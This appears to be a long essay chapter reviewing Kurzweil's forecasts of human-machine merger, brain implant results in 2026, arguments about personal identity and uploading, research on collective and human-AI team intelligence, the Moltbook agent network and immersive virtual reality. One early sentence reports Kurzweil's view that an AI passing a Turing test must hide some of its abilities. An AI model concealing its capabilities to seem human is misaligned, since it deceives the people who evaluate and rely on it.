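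- In the 2030s, the non-biological part of people's intelligence becomes the larger part, because it doubles in capability every year while the biological part stays the same.
- Billions of nanobots eventually scan the brain from inside, so that people can back up its contents and run their minds on faster hardware.
- In 2045, the machine intelligence created that year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005.

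Yearly doubling would change the balance quickly. Suppose that machine parts supply 1 per cent of a person's thinking in 2030. If their capacity doubles every year and the biological part doesn't change, they supply 56 per cent in 2037 and 99.7 per cent in 2045.

In the dialogue, Kurzweil calls the merger of people and technology "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which comes when unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. In his book of the same year, he calls the Singularity the culmination of the merger. The two descriptions are consistent if the merger begins around 2030 and is nearly complete by 2045.

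Kurzweil kept both main dates and his prediction of brain backups in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he first predicted in 1999 that an AI would pass a basic Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell it from a person in conversation. By 2024 he thought this prediction had been too cautious, because an AI already had to hide some of its abilities to seem human.

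The 2024 book puts more emphasis on remote computers. Devices in the brain would connect the neocortex, the outer layer that does much of our reasoning and perception, to simulated neurons in the cloud. Kurzweil now says that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045", a different measure from the billionfold figure for machines. He has also pushed back his timeline for brain science. In 2005 he thought it conservative to expect working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In 2024 he wrote that learning how detailed a copy of a brain must be would take a major research effort over the next two decades. The delay matters a great deal for copying a person, but less for human-level AI, because machine learning has advanced without such models.

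### Four degrees of joining

People can join their thinking to a machine to very different degrees. The loosest way is to use the machine as a tool. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a contract reads the answer and decides what to do with it, much as they would with a lawyer's letter. This is not a merger, because the person and the machine each do their own work.

People may also rely on a tool so completely that it becomes part of how they think. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue for this in *The Extended Mind* (1998), using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the same address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as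 Inga did before she thought about it. They say the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and they see no good reason why it should matter that his information is stored outside his head.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers don't extend the mind to everything a person might look up. Otto, the man in their example who uses a notebook as his memory, always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically and wrote down each entry because he had accepted it as true. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that even a very close connection to a mind does not make an object part of it. An AI assistant fits the example less well than a notebook does, because it produces conclusions that its user has never considered. It is most like Otto's notebook when the user accepts its answers without checking them, so by this standard users who check the answers would be less closely joined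 to their machines.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's case is not a merger in the strict sense, because anyone can pick up the notebook and see exactly what it contributes. If his case did count, the merger would have begun with the invention of writing.

To merge with a human mind, a machine would have to take part in remembering, reasoning or choosing, and information would have to pass both ways between it and the brain. A direct neural link lets a person communicate with a machine without using eyes, hands or speech, but the link alone is not a merger. An implant that moves a cursor, for example, does the same job as a computer mouse. A memory implant would qualify as a merger if nobody could tell its work apart from the brain's own.

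The closest degree of joining is replacement, in which artificial parts take over the work of neurons, or a computer runs a complete copy of the brain, which is called uploading. Partial replacement would be the clearest case of a merger, because living and artificial tissue would produce each thought together. After complete replacement, no biological thinking would remain for the machine to merge with. Kurzweil would still count the result as human, but only because it descended from humans.

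### What brain implants can do in 2026

Brain-computer interfaces record brain activity and turn it into commands for a device. Few people have an implanted one. According to *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, one review counted 67 people in long-term clinical trials between 1998 and 2023, while another, with broader criteria, counted 214 patients.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put a brain implant in its first participant in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the company had worked with more than 30 by November 2026. American regulators had just allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. At the end of October, no health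 authority had approved any Neuralink device for general use.

The most detailed evidence of everyday use comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates the intended speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and a language model turns them into likely words.

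He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 per cent of words right at about 31 words a minute when he voiced them, and 96.5 per cent at about 50 words a minute when he mouthed them silently. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment, which uses wires that pass through his skin. These results are impressive, but they come from one person.

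Other participants type by trying to move their fingers. One participant with a spinal cord injury reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink reports speeds of up to 40 words a minute. The fastest speech system in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of the field, reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words.

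Bits make it possible to compare words with cursor movements. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess many letters from the ones before. Counting five letters to a word gives these approximate rates:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
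|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movement, person with a spinal cord injury | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing with imagined fingers, highest speed Neuralink reports | 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech at home, man with ALS | 56 | 4.7 |
| Attempted speech, fastest system in the review | 78 | 6.5 |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13.3 |

Researchers measure cursor control by asking people to select targets on a grid. Selecting the right square out of 1,024 conveys ten bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can identify it. The man with ALS averaged 2.9 bits per second. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 with a mouse, and Neuralink says a participant named Nick exceeded 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

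Much higher figures measure how fast a device can transfer data rather than how fast a person has communicated with it. Paradromics, another company developing implants, claims in *Think Fast* that its device can transfer more than 200 bits per second. The first participant in the company's speech trial is a 68-year-old woman from Michigan whose motor neuron disease makes her speech hard to understand, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*.

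### From restoring movement to extending thought

In *The Merge*, Vance writes that Musk thinks these implants lead towards a future in which humans and machines become one. So far they have restored abilities lost to illness or injury. They mostly read the commands that a brain would otherwise send to the muscles. Some experimental systems also restore a sense of touch, but none improves a person's ability to reason.

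Adding electrodes to a brain implant may not speed up its user much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people handle about 10 bits per second whether they are typing, moving, perceiving or remembering. The figure counts only differences that affect the outcome of the task. In typing, for example, it includes which key a person presses but not how hard. If the limit is how fast people decide what to do next, a better implant will carry out their decisions more accurately but won't help them decide faster. At 10 bits per second, a person's decisions over a 16-hour day would fit into 72 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

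Jiang also doubts that an implant could load a physical skill into a brain. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, so copying it into someone else would not produce the same playing. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

Kurzweil has a good answer to the 10-bit limit, which measures behaviour. Jiang accepts that faster activity may go on inside the brain. An artificial extension of the neocortex could exchange signals with neurons directly, as brain regions do with one another, without relying on spoken words or deliberate choices.

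But such an exchange would need a far larger connection. About 200 million nerve fibres link the two halves of a human brain. When surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, one half can respond to something that the other has not seen. Nobody knows how many fibres the halves need to work as one mind. It may be far fewer than 200 million, but present implants have only a few hundred to a few thousand electrodes. Starting from 1,000 in 2026, the number of electrodes would have to double nearly 18 times to match the number of fibres. At one doubling a year, that would happen in 2044, shortly before Kurzweil's date. However, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, matching the number of fibres would take more than 120 years.

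The pace may have increased since, and very capable AI could speed up the engineering. Kurzweil's timetable probably depends on this. His forecasts for machine intelligence have been much more accurate than his forecast that nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s, so machines may surpass human ability well before people have any way to connect their minds to them.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

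If engineers did learn to replace parts of a brain, a patient would want to know who would wake up afterwards. Chalmers addressed half of this question in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour therefore never changes. Suppose that the person is conscious at the start but not at the end. There are two ways this could happen:

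- Consciousness vanishes all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then remove all experience, although the neurons before it had made no difference.
- Consciousness fades gradually. Halfway through, the person would see a bright red apple as a dull pink but sincerely insist that it looked bright red, while reasoning as well as ever.

Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would persist. Searle had imagined a third possibility, in which the patient notices the loss and tries to cry out but hears their own voice say that everything is fine. Chalmers can answer that the chips do exactly what the neurons did, so no brain activity would produce the attempt to cry out.

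People can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients have damaged reasoning, whereas the person whose neurons are replaced by chips does not. This makes his argument fairly strong, though it rests on what seems plausible rather than on proof. It also applies only to exact replacements. Kurzweil wants parts that work much better than neurons, and the argument does not establish that experience would stay the same if the parts did something different.

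Even if the being at the end is conscious, it may not be the same person. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers considers replacing 1 per cent of a brain every month. It seems odd to say that the person dies in any particular month, so the person apparently survives all 100. Making a copy looks much riskier. If a scanner left the original brain unharmed, the original person would still be alive and the copy would be someone else. Destroying the original afterwards would not turn the copy into that person.

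Kurzweil's idea of a backup runs into this problem. In the 2024 book, as quoted in The New Republic, he compares a mind to a JPEG file, which looks the same whether it is on a floppy disk or a flash drive. But unlike a picture, which can be on both disks at once, one person cannot be two people. The comparison supports the claim that a copy could have a mind like the original's, but it gives the original no reason to expect to wake up as the copy.

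The philosopher Derek Parfit denied that this should worry us. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. If both patients woke with his memories and character, he could not be identical to both, since they would be two people. Yet he would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and a double success could hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection rather than identity. Such connections include memories, intentions and character that carry over from the earlier person to the later one.

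On Parfit's view, careful replacement would preserve everything worth caring about, and even a copy might be about as good as ordinary survival. But psychological connection comes in degrees. Someone who kept 90 per cent of their memories, aims and traits each year would have only about 4 per cent left after 30 years. A person who expanded their mind a millionfold by 2045 could lose their connection to their earlier self even if no single upgrade seemed like a loss.

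Susan Schneider makes a central objection to Kurzweil in *Artificial You* (2019): a full merger with machines might end the life of the person who hoped to gain from it. Kurzweil regards a person as a pattern of information that can survive a change of material. Schneider points out that enhancement changes the pattern, so he needs to say how much change a person can survive, and any limit seems arbitrary. If a person is instead a living brain, replacing the brain kills the person, however slowly surgeons do it. If a person is a soul, nobody knows whether the soul would remain after chips replaced the brain.

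A defender of merging could reply that children change enormously as they grow up and still survive. This answers the objection about patterns fairly well, but not the view that a person is a living brain, because a child keeps the same brain throughout. Schneider's argument is a good reason not to assume that a merger would be safe, though it does not prove that one would be fatal. Asking the person afterward would not settle the question, because a copy with all of their memories would also sincerely report having survived.

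### Merged or replaced

Even if the person survives, they may be giving way to the machine rather than merging with it. The brain's share of the computation is a poor guide to which is happening. A brain that did only 0.3 per cent of the thinking could still choose the aims that the rest served, much as a captain decides where a ship goes without supplying any of its power.

A better test of whether a brain and a machine have merged is what would happen if either stopped working. They have merged if losing either one would substantially change what the whole concludes and chooses. If losing the brain would make no difference, the machine has replaced it, even if the brain is still alive and the person still feels in charge.

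The machine part's speed makes it harder for the brain to keep its influence. Jiang argues that activity an implant can decode counts as a person's own expression only once the person has recognised and approved it. For example, a word may be active in the brain even though the person has decided not to say it. At 10 bits per second, a person could approve at most ten yes-or-no decisions a second. If the machine part made a million decisions a second, at least 999,990 of them would go ahead without approval.

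The person could still make the most important decisions, since choosing one of 1,024 possible goals takes only ten bits. But the machine part would probably produce the list of goals. A link that can send signals into the brain could also change what the person wants, and then their approval of a decision would no longer be independent evidence that they had influenced it.

With yearly doubling, the biological share in the earlier example falls from 0.3 per cent in 2045 to about three parts in a million in 2055. Hutter's argument that the biological part would eventually become unnecessary would then apply fully, unless people had reserved some decisions for that part or limited the growth of the rest.

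## Human and machine intelligence combined in groups and networks

People and machines can also combine their intelligence by working in groups, without implants, as in Vinge's idea of a network that "wakes up" together with its users. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems together. A surgical team has it even though the surgeon, nurses and anaesthetist keep separate minds, so collective intelligence can grow without minds merging.

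### From the noosphere to the global brain

The nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism because its parts depend on one another more as it grows. He thought the comparison failed for the mind, because an animal's consciousness is concentrated in its nervous system, while a society has no organ that thinks and feels for the rest. The systems theorist Heylighen points out in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that Spencer had no concept of a worldwide information network, which later writers treated as society's missing brain.

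The best known of them is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest whose main works appeared only after his death in 1955. He called the global network of thought and communication the noosphere. He believed that evolution produces things with ever more connections between their parts, and that consciousness increases with these connections. He expected humanity to become "a single vast grain of thought on the cosmic scale" as trade and communication bound people together.

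Teilhard's theory doesn't explain why more connections should produce a single mind rather than just more communication. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress later suggested that a new level of organisation appears once a system has about ten billion closely connected parts. He attributed this number to the brain and thought humanity would soon reach it. Heylighen objects that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. Even the corrected number would not support the argument, because an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

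In 1938, H. G. Wells made a more practical proposal for a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. It would have given humanity a shared store of knowledge, but not a way to make decisions.

Heylighen's global brain consists of people, computers and the links between them, with nobody in control. He proposes two mechanisms. First, the web could learn from its users. If many readers go from page A to page B and then to page C, software could strengthen those links and eventually add a direct link from A to C, much as connections between neurons strengthen with use. Second, people can coordinate through the traces they leave in a shared medium, a process Heylighen calls stigmergy. For example, one person writes half a Wikipedia article, and another notices what is missing and adds it, without either giving instructions.

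Cooperation is harder to explain, because separate individuals have rarely evolved into parts of a larger whole when free riders could take the benefits without contributing. Heylighen answers that people who share knowledge still have it afterwards, so they lose little by sharing it. This works well for Wikipedia but less well for problems such as climate change, where cooperating requires sacrifices, and it doesn't deal with people who profit from adding spam or lies. He also expects pressure to conform to bring free riders into line, but a group whose members all think alike has fewer ideas to choose from.

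Neither the noosphere nor this global brain requires superintelligent machines. Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, predicts that the superhuman intelligence of the Singularity will be spread across people and artefacts rather than concentrated in one AI. Schneider describes a global brain that does depend on exceptional machines. In her argument, AI improves until "hyperintelligent" systems, which may be superintelligent or only extraordinary at certain tasks, are widespread on the internet. People who wire themselves into these systems become nodes of the global brain. Heylighen's version would lose most of its knowledge and purpose without people, but Schneider's might continue without them.

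### Whether groups have a general intelligence

Psychologists can't experiment on a planet-wide mind, but they have tested small groups. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called general intelligence. *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), by Anita Woolley and colleagues, reports a search for a similar factor in groups.

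Woolley and her colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups and had them solve puzzles, negotiate, make moral decisions and brainstorm. The first study had 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours, and the second had 152 groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for about 43 to 44 per cent of the variation in their performance.

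The factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* gives a correlation of 0.52 for computerised draughts in the first study and 0.28 for architectural design in the second. Squaring these correlations shows that the factor accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in performance at draughts and 8 per cent at architectural design. The members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with the group factor, at about 0.15. Groups scored higher when their members were better at perceiving other people's emotions and shared speaking turns more equally. Groups with more women also did better, but their members' greater sensitivity to emotion fully accounted for this.

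Other researchers dispute what the factor measures. *High-performing teams* reports that Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. If they are right, a group's intelligence depends mostly on how intelligent its members are. The test of sensitivity to emotion is also doubtful, because many people score near the maximum and are hard to tell apart.

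Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) explain in *Unsocial Intelligence* that factor analysis can show that a common cause could have produced a pattern of results, but not that it did, because other causes could produce the same pattern. They are discussing individual intelligence, but the point applies equally to groups. For example, some groups might do better at everything because their members try harder.

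Woolley and colleagues have replicated their findings several times, and a 2021 analysis of 1,356 groups by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others supported the factor's existence. *g versus c*, a separate pair of meta-analyses, found that later performance had an average correlation of 0.26 with the factor and almost none with the members' IQ, but most of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. There is good evidence that some groups are better than others at many tasks, but much weaker evidence that one general ability is the reason.

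Even a real factor would only rank groups against one another, not show that a group can do more than its best member. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats that question as a separate line of research, on synergy. In 1989, Larry Michaelsen and colleagues gave students the same tests alone and then in groups, and 215 of 222 groups outscored their best member. But a group can do this just by pooling answers. If three students each know the answer to a different question, together they get three right instead of one, even though each question was one that some member could already answer. Much of what groups achieve may be pooling of this kind, which is still useful and works best when the members know different things.

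### The case for a plural intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the Singularity will also be a group achievement. All three work with a Google research team that studies intelligence. They think the idea of a single giant mind that improves itself to godlike levels is "almost certainly wrong". Their argument has three steps:

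- Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways for individuals to think together, rather than from better individual brains.
- AI continues this sequence, because language models learn from the written record of people communicating with one another.
- The next leap will therefore come from societies of people and AI, which will grow more like a city than like a single mind.

Their examples of earlier leaps include the larger social groups of primates, language, and the institutions that writing made possible. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain could serve an accounting system that managed an economy he did not understand. They expect AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, to continue this pattern. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

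In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) describe society as a network of human and machine agents whose interactions matter more than the agents' individual traits. They prefer the phrase "intelligence expansion" because it covers gradual growth as well as an explosion.

The historical premise is only partly right. Language and writing let people achieve far more without better brains. But the primate example counts against the premise, because its evidence is that species living in larger groups have a larger neocortex, so their individual brains improved along with their social lives. Evans and colleagues also appeal to the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to animals. In that transition, cells became parts of one organism rather than remaining a society of independent members, and some of them formed a brain with one mind.

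People may also have had to cooperate for reasons that don't apply to machines. Nobody can enlarge their own brain or copy a skill into someone else's, so people who want to solve harder problems have to work with others. But engineers can make an AI model larger, so past leaps give little guidance on whether one large machine or many smaller ones would do better.

Evans and colleagues cite Vinge and Kurzweil as sources for the single-mind picture, but neither writer fits it well. Vinge's routes to superintelligence included networks of machines and people, and Kurzweil expects people in general to merge with machines. Good described a single machine, but the feedback in his argument could equally occur among a million AI researchers who jointly design their successors. An intelligence explosion could therefore involve many minds and still be as fast as Good expected.

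### A machine that argues with itself

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on the experiment that their essay relies on most. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and four ordinary language models. They then used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in the working, such as questions with answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements.

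The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions with answers than that of the most similar ordinary model, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. Both figures are adjusted for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In its reasoning on one chemistry problem, the AI judge identified five viewpoints, including that of a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. The ordinary model worked through the same problem in a single voice and got it wrong.

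To test whether conversation improves the answers, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a smaller model that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it. The model had to solve Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

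They also trained a small model on these puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Even so, its output began to show self-questioning and internal disagreement. A version first trained on written dialogues learned faster than one first trained on monologues, reaching 38 per cent accuracy after 40 training steps, against 28 per cent. The version without any initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

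These results are good evidence that a model reasons better when it questions itself and changes approach, though the causal tests used small models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles. They are much weaker evidence about societies, because all the voices come from one model with one store of knowledge, and another AI decided where one voice ended and the next began. When Kim and colleagues checked that AI on transcripts of real debates, it matched words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers but only 69 per cent with four.

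Members of a real society know different things and have different interests. They may lie, free ride or refuse to cooperate, and none of this arises when one model writes every part. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining such a discussion. If it is one mind, the experiment supports the idea of a single intelligent machine at least as well as the idea of a society of them, because a machine that can argue productively with itself has less need for a society.

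### People and AI in the same team

Evans and colleagues call teams of people and AI "centaurs". *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on such teams published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Teams tended to lose performance when they made decisions and did better when they created something, such as text.

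Whether combining helped also depended on who was better to begin with, as two of the experiments illustrate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

This is probably because someone has to decide whose answer to use. People who know birds well can often tell when the AI is wrong, but people who can barely spot a fake review are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes, so they sometimes overrule it when it is right. Today's AI systems are better at most such tasks than the old ones in these experiments. If the pattern still holds, human involvement would make more decisions worse as AI improves, as it did with the hotel reviews.

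Later experiments tested generative AI on creative work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI produced ideas that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. Adding a second person to someone with AI therefore barely improved the average quality of ideas, though pairs with AI were the most likely to produce exceptional ones. The main comparison did not include AI working alone, so it cannot show how much the people contributed.

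Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) assigned more than 2,000 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. People with an AI partner produced more per worker and wrote better text, but pairs of people made better images. This fits the idea that combining people and AI helps when they have different strengths. The human pairs' advantage in images may be temporary, since AI-generated images have improved quickly.

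### Better ideas that are more alike

AI can improve each person's ideas while reducing the variety of ideas across a group. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found this in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), which reanalysed earlier experiments. In one experiment, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Those who worked without AI all had distinct ideas, but only 6 per cent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT were unique, and several of these people gave their toy the same name.

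AI can improve each person's ideas but make the group less likely to succeed if it also makes those ideas more alike. Suppose ten people each have an independent idea with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. If AI raises each idea's chance to 15 per cent but everyone has the same idea, the group's chance falls to 15 per cent.

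Groups of AI agents can lose variety too. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites studies in which populations of agents developed shared conventions and collective biases without central direction, and in which dense communication led agents to settle too early on the same scientific ideas. A global brain would be especially prone to this because it would connect everyone so closely, and the pressure to conform that Heylighen describes would make it worse.

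Designers can try to keep people's ideas from becoming more alike. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that present several personas, reports evidence that such designs can widen the range of perspectives users encounter. But if millions of people consult the same five personas, each person may encounter more variety while their ideas still converge.

### Moltbook

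Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Evans and colleagues call it an "embryonic" glimpse of a society of human and machine minds. People were supposed to watch while the agents posted. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) analysed a dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the network's first twelve days.

It is not clear how much of this activity came from AI. The security company Wiz reported in February 2026 that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that anyone could post while pretending to be an agent. Lewis addresses this by focusing on three agents whose machine signatures, she argues, rule out human control. The signatures are reasonable evidence about those three agents, but not about the rest of the network.

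Software can also write a post on a human's instructions. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that stores an agent's character and memories in ordinary text files. One file is used to start the agent on a schedule, and the agent reads the others and can rewrite them. The character file is stored on the owner's computer or a virtual machine, so the owner can describe a mystic or a revolutionary in it and have the agent write posts as that character.

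Lewis found agents that used human traditions in practical ways. Scholars of the hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, judge a report by the chain of people who passed it on. Agents on Moltbook turned this into a security procedure for checking new skills and memories. This could be an early sign of machine culture. To show collective intelligence, however, researchers would need to find problems that the network solved but one good agent with the same computing power could not, since the number of posts is not evidence of it.

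### When a group would be one mind

A group can hold views that its members do not share. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to release a product, and all agree to release it only if it is both safe and useful.

| | Safe? | Useful? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

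Each director is consistent, but a majority holds that the product is safe, a majority that it is useful, and a majority that it should not be released. To be consistent, the board must sometimes adopt a conclusion that most directors reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group that does this reliably has beliefs and aims of its own. On this view, a well-run company can be a single agent. Moltbook is not a single agent, because nothing makes its agents' opinions consistent or turns them into joint action.

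A group can act as one agent without being one mind in the way a person is. The halves of a brain are far more closely connected than people in a meeting, who exchange only a few words a second. Copies of an AI system that shared all their memories could be much more closely connected than any group of people. Evans and colleagues give the example of an agent that splits itself up to solve a problem and call it a society, but if close connection makes one mind, it may be one mind doing several things at once.

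A single mind in the fullest sense would also have experiences of its own. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that groups may already have them. Materialists hold that everything about the mind is physical. Most of them think that rabbits are conscious, and that an alien with a body very unlike ours could be too. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose brains are spread across detachable limbs that communicate by light, and others whose heads contain colonies of insects instead of neurons. If such aliens behaved as intelligently as people do, it would seem like prejudice to deny their consciousness.

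The United States resembles these aliens in many ways. Its citizens exchange enormous amounts of information, and the country monitors its surroundings, responds to threats, pursues goals and issues statements about itself. Schwitzgebel finds no good materialist reason to count the aliens as conscious but not the country.

Schwitzgebel finds it arbitrary to object that a conscious being cannot have other conscious beings as parts. If tiny conscious creatures moved into someone's head and did exactly what that person's neurons had done, it would be strange if the person's experience vanished because of what the creatures felt. A more promising objection is that the country is much less intelligent and less coordinated than the aliens, and that its parts communicate much more slowly. But rabbits are not very intelligent either, so a materialist would still have to say how much coordination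 consciousness requires.

Schwitzgebel accepts that readers could avoid concluding that the country is conscious by rejecting materialism, or by finding a principle that excludes the country but not the aliens. But if his argument is right, a global brain could be conscious without superintelligent machines, and its members might never know. Edgar Allan Poe, whom Heylighen quotes, imagined the Earth as a vast conscious being that is no more aware of us than we are of the microbes inside us.

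### Who would be responsible

A group can be held responsible without being conscious. Courts can fine a company because it has a legal identity, property to lose and officers who can change its behaviour. The global brain has none of these, and if it has no controller, nobody can be held responsible for it as a whole.

Smaller networks raise the same problem. Suppose a company's hiring agent asks a second firm's agent to rank applicants, and the ranking excludes people over fifty. The company can blame the second firm, which can blame the developer of the underlying model, and each may be partly right. Evans and colleagues propose institutions in which AI systems check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit the hiring agent. They compare these institutions to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are clear no matter who fills them.

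Auditing could expose the discrimination, but the comparison leaves out how courts hold people to their roles. A judge who takes bribes can lose her job and go to prison. An agent that its owner can delete, copy or rename has no comparable reason to fear punishment, so a person or organisation that can be penalised must be responsible for each role. In the hiring case, a workable rule would make the company liable to the applicants and let it recover the money from its suppliers. Courts could apply this rule without deciding whether the agents formed one mind, but they would need a record of which organisation deployed each agent.

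## What it takes for virtual reality to be indistinguishable from physical reality

Kurzweil expects that the nanobots that would join minds to machines would also erase the distinction between physical and virtual reality. In *The Human Machine Merger*, a talk at the computer-graphics conference SIGGRAPH in July 2000, Kurzweil (2001) described billions of nanobots taking up positions beside every nerve fibre that carries signals from the senses. They would do nothing while a person wanted to stay in physical reality. When the person chose to enter a virtual environment, they would suppress the signals from the eyes, ears and skin and replace them with the ones that environment would have produced.

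The nanobots would also intercept commands to the muscles. Someone who decided to raise a hand would see and feel a virtual hand go up while the physical arm stayed still. Several people could share an environment and choose any bodies they liked. Kurzweil thought the nanobots could adjust emotions too, because surgeons had once made everything seem hilarious to a girl by stimulating a spot in her brain.

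He predicted this system for 2030. He expected a simpler one by 2009, in which glasses or contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina. It would give full immersion in sight and sound but only limited touch.

### What became of the dates

The simpler system did not arrive when Kurzweil predicted. He told an audience in February 2005 that images written to the retina would provide full-immersion virtual reality by 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil (2006) later expected it "early in the next decade".

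Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded the 2010 prediction "essentially correct", which allowed for it to come true by about 2013. His evidence was Microsoft's Kinect, a camera that tracks a player's movements, and three-dimensional television. Neither surrounds the viewer with a virtual scene. The Oculus Rift, the headset that revived consumer virtual reality, went on sale in 2016 and used small screens behind lenses instead of writing images on the retina. Kurzweil was right about the direction but several years early, and few people wear such devices all day. IEEE Spectrum complained that he defended some predictions by their exact wording and others by very loose readings, so many could hardly be proved wrong.

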